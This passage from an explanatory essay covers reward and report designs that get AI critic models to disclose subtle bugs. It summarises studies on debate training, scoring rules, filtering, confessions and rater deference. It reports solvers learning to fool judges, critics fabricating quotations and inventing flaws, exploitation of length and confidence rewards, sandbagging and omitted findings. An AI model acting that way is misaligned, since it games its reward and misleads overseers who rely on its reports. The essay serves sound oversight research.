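Later fixes are much less useful for measuring precision. At most 8.1% of the findings in any full search matched a bug that maintainers fixed, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. Maintainers may leave a real bug unfixed because they don't know about it or have more urgent work. If they rely on the critic's reports to decide what to fix, its omissions will also distort the record of fixes that developers use to check it.

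The record takes years to fill in. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will fix 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs in the original copies within ten years, so only about a quarter to a third of them came to light in the first 18 months. If the double withdrawal happens in one run in a million, it would occur about once every 100 days at a bank that processes 10,000 withdrawals a day.

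## Rewards and report formats that favour disclosure

A penalty for a missed flaw applies only after someone else finds the flaw, which could take months for the double withdrawal. Developers can also change a critic's reward or report format so that the critic benefits from disclosing a subtle finding during the review.

### Critics paid to win an argument

In debate training, one model answers a question, a second argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge decides. The critic earns whatever the solver loses. Suppose the judge rejects the withdrawal program 10% of the time if the critic stays silent, and 37% of the time if the critic describes the timing bug. The critic earns 0.10 on average by staying silent and 0.37 by reporting the bug. Unconvincing findings carry no separate penalty, so the critic gains from any objection that makes the judge more likely to reject the answer, including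 an invented one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this on competition-style maths questions. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model in place of the human rater. One model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout and voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

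| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

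The difference after the peak was more important, because developers who don't have correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if by the judge or a critic, and the judge's responses eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

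The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of questions, which won some votes but seldom a majority. Opposed rewards thus discouraged silence, but a critic that nearly always objects can't usefully confirm that a solution is correct either. Preliminary versions that allowed a draw, which might have given the critic a reason to concede, did no better than training without a critic.

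The critic's fabrications got worse when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

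Opposed rewards might also work on a critic that tries to conceal flaws. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the judge, which included defending wrong answers. At first it missed blatant errors or accepted flawed maths as correct. Later, with the weakened judge, it often invented flaws, and training did not correct this. This is a mild test, however, because training can probably override an instruction in a prompt more easily than a learned motive.

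### What a word limit leaves out

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. The researchers expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

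Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Suppose a full explanation of the double withdrawal takes 120 words and convinces the judge 45% of the time, but a 50-word version convinces it only 15% of the time. A complaint that the program doesn't specify how to round pennies takes 30 words and works 25% of the time. The critic's best choice is to report the double withdrawal if the limit is 150 words, but to complain about rounding if it is 50. A tight limit can therefore bring back the bias against subtle findings.

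Debate also gives the critic little reason to report more than one serious flaw. The critic was instructed to name the single error that changed the outcome, and the judge decided only whether the final answer was right. If the withdrawal program also crashed every Sunday, the critic could win by reporting the crash and would gain nothing by also reporting the double withdrawal. Debate is therefore better suited to producing a yes-or-no verdict than a complete list of flaws.

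Even a critic with good information may struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained critics on a fixed solver's answers, with rewards based on the correct answers. The critics learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved slowly when rewarded only if the judge reached the right verdict after reading their argument. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Sceptical raters cause the same difficulty when critics report timing bugs.

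### When a weak judge benefits

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic makes a weaker judge more accurate. They did no training, and their critic was free to agree with the solver. The judge labelled answers to programming problems or visual logic puzzles as right or wrong, after hearing from the solver alone or from both the solver and a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

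| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

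The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Because there were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, the study can't show which condition matters more.

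*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter write-up by the same researchers, gives two examples. In the first, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to $s$. Without a critic, the judge ran the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum can't be less than $2n-1$, so $n = 3$ and $s = 3$ is impossible, but the program's test accepted these values. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

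In the second example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when $n = 0$. The judge wrote a table that wrongly claimed the code handled this case separately, and confidently dismissed the objection, even though it took only seconds to check. If that verdict had set the critic's reward, reporting the failure would have lowered it.

Later speeches from either side hardly changed the verdicts in the successful pairs, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit. Replies were valuable in Kenton's experiment, but there training had pushed the critic to bluff, and the solver's reply could expose the bluff.

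### Doubtful findings with a probability attached

A critic could also state how likely each finding is to be true, instead of choosing between a firm claim and silence. Developers can reward accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which the critic does best on average by stating the true probability of the event being scored. The best-known example is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of $(x-y)^2$, where $x$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

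The event matters as much as the rule. If raters decide $y$, it records whether they confirmed the finding, which happens with probability $q$. The average penalty is then

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $x = q$. The critic is 90% sure of the timing bug, but raters confirm only 37% of such findings, so it does best to say 37%.

| Stated probability | Average penalty if raters decide | Average penalty if the truth decides |
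|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 37% | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Developers could try to convert the stated figure back. If they know how often raters confirm true and false findings of this kind, $k_1 = 0.4$ and $k_0 = 0.1$, they can calculate

$$p = \frac{q - k_0}{k_1 - k_0} = \frac{0.37 - 0.10}{0.40 - 0.10} = 0.9$$

They could use planted flaws and deliberately false claims to estimate how often raters confirm true and false findings. But the conversion magnifies errors in these estimates, so a three-point error in $q$ shifts the answer by ten points. If raters confirm true and false findings equally often, the stated probability contains no information about whether a finding is true.

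The critic also needs an incentive to report the finding at all. Under the Brier penalty alone, it loses nothing by staying silent and loses something on average by reporting any uncertain finding. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state their confidence in an answer by giving them a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. If the same rule is applied to findings, with confirmation in place of correctness, the reward is $y-(x-y)^2$. A critic that states $x = q$ then earns $q^2$ on average, which is never negative. It earns 0.14 for the timing finding instead of losing 0.23, so it does better to report the finding and label it as doubtful.

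An invented finding with a 10% chance of confirmation also earns 0.01. Developers could deduct 0.04 per finding, which would make reporting worthwhile only above a 20% chance of confirmation. The invented finding would then reduce the critic's reward, while the timing finding would still earn 0.10. The critic would leave out flaws that raters almost never confirm.

Other scoring rules can have worse side effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the Brier score's limited range matters. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no limit on its penalties, so a model may score better by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence than by attempting a right one. If confirmation earns a reward of 1 and the penalty uses natural logarithms, the timing finding would lose 0.29 on average, while an obviously false finding labelled 0% would lose nothing. Only findings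 with more than about a 65% chance of confirmation would be worth reporting. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) considers schemes in which the reward for correctness varies with stated confidence, and shows that models exploit such rewards on practical datasets.

A probability can still be useful when it reflects raters' doubts. With the earlier costs, the double withdrawal was worth reporting even at a 17% chance of being real. A reader who mistakes "37%" for the chance that the bug exists will underrate the bug but should still check it.

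### Searching first and filtering later

A critic that searches for flaws and decides which to report in a single step leaves no record of those it dropped. Developers can split the work into two stages, where the first lists every possible flaw and the second decides which ones the reader sees. The first stage's instructions should then not mention filtering. According to gu-log's blog summary of Anthropic's guidance, *After Opus 4.7* (2026), telling Claude Opus 4.7 both to find all issues and to report only severe ones can lower recall, because the model follows the wording literally.

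Rewarding the first stage for coverage requires a list of flaws to compare with. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses experts' notes on mathematical proofs. A second model checks whether a critic found the first fatal error and all the relevant lesser ones, and whether it added false ones. The second model's verdict determines the critic's reward in training. But notes are never complete. Song scored reviews against planted errors and counted any other finding as false, even if it correctly identified a flaw that was already there. A critic trained on such scores would lose reward for reporting the double withdrawal in a program whose planted flaw was something else. Developers should have unmatched findings checked separately.

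Repeated searches can also uncover what a critic usually leaves out. A critic that mentions the timing bug in only 1% of its reviews has a 95% chance of mentioning it at least once in 300. But the second stage then has to recognise one good finding among hundreds of bad ones.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the reward depended only on the score, the critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a problem, as long as the score was right. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a second model's rating of whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

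This rating discourages invention more than omission, because a critic that names one fatal error can justify a score of 0 without mentioning a second. The procedure for labelling new proofs is riskier. The critic reviews each proof several times, and a majority of second-stage checks must confirm any problem it reports. If no problem is confirmed, the proof is labelled correct. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and used them in place of human labels in the last two rounds of training. But if every review misses a flaw, the proof is still labelled correct, and a later critic that finds the flaw loses reward.

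Majority votes also magnify raters' scepticism. If each of nine independent checks has a 40% chance of confirming the timing bug, a majority confirms it only 27% of the time. The same vote reduces the chance of accepting an invented finding from 10% to about 0.1%, so it raises precision but lowers recall.

Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* shows both effects in a real product. Kodus, which sells an automatic code reviewer, ran the tests itself on 136 known bugs. In one run, a vote among several models removed 135 of 294 false findings but also 31 of 83 true ones, so precision rose only from 22% to 25%. In another, a single check discarded seven serious findings, including one about timing, because it treated its own uncertainty as evidence against them.

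Kodus changed the rule so that its filter could discard a finding only if it had a concrete reason to think the finding was wrong. The share of known bugs that reached developers roughly doubled, but more false findings also got through. In a separate attempt to find more bugs, searching several times raised the number found from 72 to 84 and the number of false findings from 170 to 328. Kodus found that results could vary by about six bugs between runs even when nothing was changed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

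The voting figures also show why developers should keep the findings that the filter removes. Of the 166 discarded findings, 31 (19%) were real, so a random check of 50 would turn up about nine. Checking discarded findings is much easier than checking clean verdicts, because the critic has already described each suspected flaw. Anthropic's Code Review also has a second stage that removes false alarms. Anthropic reports that 84% of its own code changes over 1,000 lines receive findings, 7.5 on average. Those figures count only the findings that passed the filter, so readers can't tell from them how many real flaws it removed.

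An empty review can also result from a malfunction. In one installation of Kodus, the first stage raised ten findings but developers received none, because a broken component had rated them all "medium" and the system posted only those rated "high". A report that listed the number of findings removed at each stage would have revealed the problem immediately.

### Evidence that raters can run

The filter and the rater both work better if the critic supplies a test whose result would be different if the finding were false. Running the withdrawal program many times is a poor test, because 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of showing the bug. A script that pauses the first request after it reads the balance, lets the second one finish and then resumes the first would show the bug every time. This script raises the confirmation rate for true findings and lowers it for false ones, since a program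 with a proper lock would pass.

Jin and Chen tested a filter of this kind. The critic had to propose a corrected program with each complaint, and the filter ran both versions. It discarded the complaint if the original passed and the correction failed, and kept it if the original failed and the correction passed. On one set of programming tasks, the filter lowered the rates at which five models rejected correct programs by 19 to 55 percentage points.

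A replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), warns that a project's existing tests may not cover new behaviour, so a filter may lack reliable tests for judging findings about new code. If the bank's tests made one withdrawal at a time, both the faulty program and the corrected one would pass. A filter that treated the faulty program's pass as a refutation would remove the finding. Passing tests should count against a finding only if they would have caught the flaw it describes.

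Some findings can't be checked with a test, such as a complaint that a design will be hard to maintain. A second critic can still help by criticising the first one's critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that people find this easier because each round narrows what they have to assess and moves their attention from details to general principles. Shao and colleagues found that models needed fewer examples to learn to check reported problems than to learn to find them. But a critique of a critique starts from what the first critic listed, so it may miss whatever the first critic left out.

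### Raters who defer to the model

Help with checking does not always make raters more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a model answered questions better than people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, and those who exchanged none did best. The researchers suggest that some of the benefit of working with the model may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

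Accepting a model's answer whenever you can't judge it yourself can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answers on the rest, of which 75% are right. Together they score about 83%, although the person caught none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer. A rater who treats findings this way accepts every claim about timing that they can't verify, and so rewards invented findings almost as much as true ones.

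Recchia and colleagues then had 106 people each answer 48 questions on surgery, law and Lojban translation. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. The lists made no significant difference. People with them got 73% right and people without them got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting them all.

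Researching GPT-4's wrong answers even made people more confident in them, and several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Someone who looks for bugs after a critic reports none, and finds none, could likewise become more confident, even if they had little chance of finding the double withdrawal. The experiment tested only simple aids and non-experts, and experts judged that just 39% of the suggested research points would help on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A rater given points to research still has to find and interpret the evidence, while a script that shows £200 leaving a £100 account leaves the rater much less to do.

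### Asking a critic what it left out

Developers could also train the critic to write a second report about its own omissions. In 2025, OpenAI trained models to follow an answer with a "confession", which earns reward only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model keeps its reward for the original answer even if it confesses to cheating. Punishing a critic for omitting flaws it knew about gives it a reason to avoid finding them. Confessions avoid this problem because the critic loses nothing by admitting an omission.

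Rewarding honest confessions depends on their being easier to verify than lies are to sustain. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weak judge rated both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to label sentences with false word counts, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. Yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, because the judge could easily verify a failure that the model had pointed out.

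A critic could confess that it suspected a problem with overlapping withdrawals but left it out, or that it never considered overlapping withdrawals. A judge could check either confession against a record of the critic's reasoning and the files it opened, without knowing whether the bug exists. If the judge rewarded the confession only when it could confirm the bug, the critic would again have reason to withhold its suspicion. The judge should also reward an honest statement that nothing was left out, or the critic will learn to invent omissions.

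In a later training run, models became much more likely to admit bad behaviour when it had occurred, while their reports of good behaviour changed little. Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging. Most of the apparent failures on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a limit on its score. Tests like these are quite different from asking a critic about flaws it left out.

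Other research suggests that such training can carry over to new kinds of admission. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden goals. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), models trained on narrow sets of bad examples could describe the broader habits they had picked up, such as giving false information. A critic might similarly be able to report that it tends to ignore timing bugs, even if it can't list the ones it missed.

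*Split Personality Training* also points out that training a model to confess changes the same network that does its ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. The paper's method instead puts honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task.

Confessions are least reliable where a critic doesn't realise that anything is wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. A critic that has learned to treat timing bugs as unimportant may not regard leaving one out as an omission. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but reveal nothing about problems the form doesn't ask about. A form could ask critics whether they had checked for timing bugs, but only if the developers had already thought of such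 bugs.
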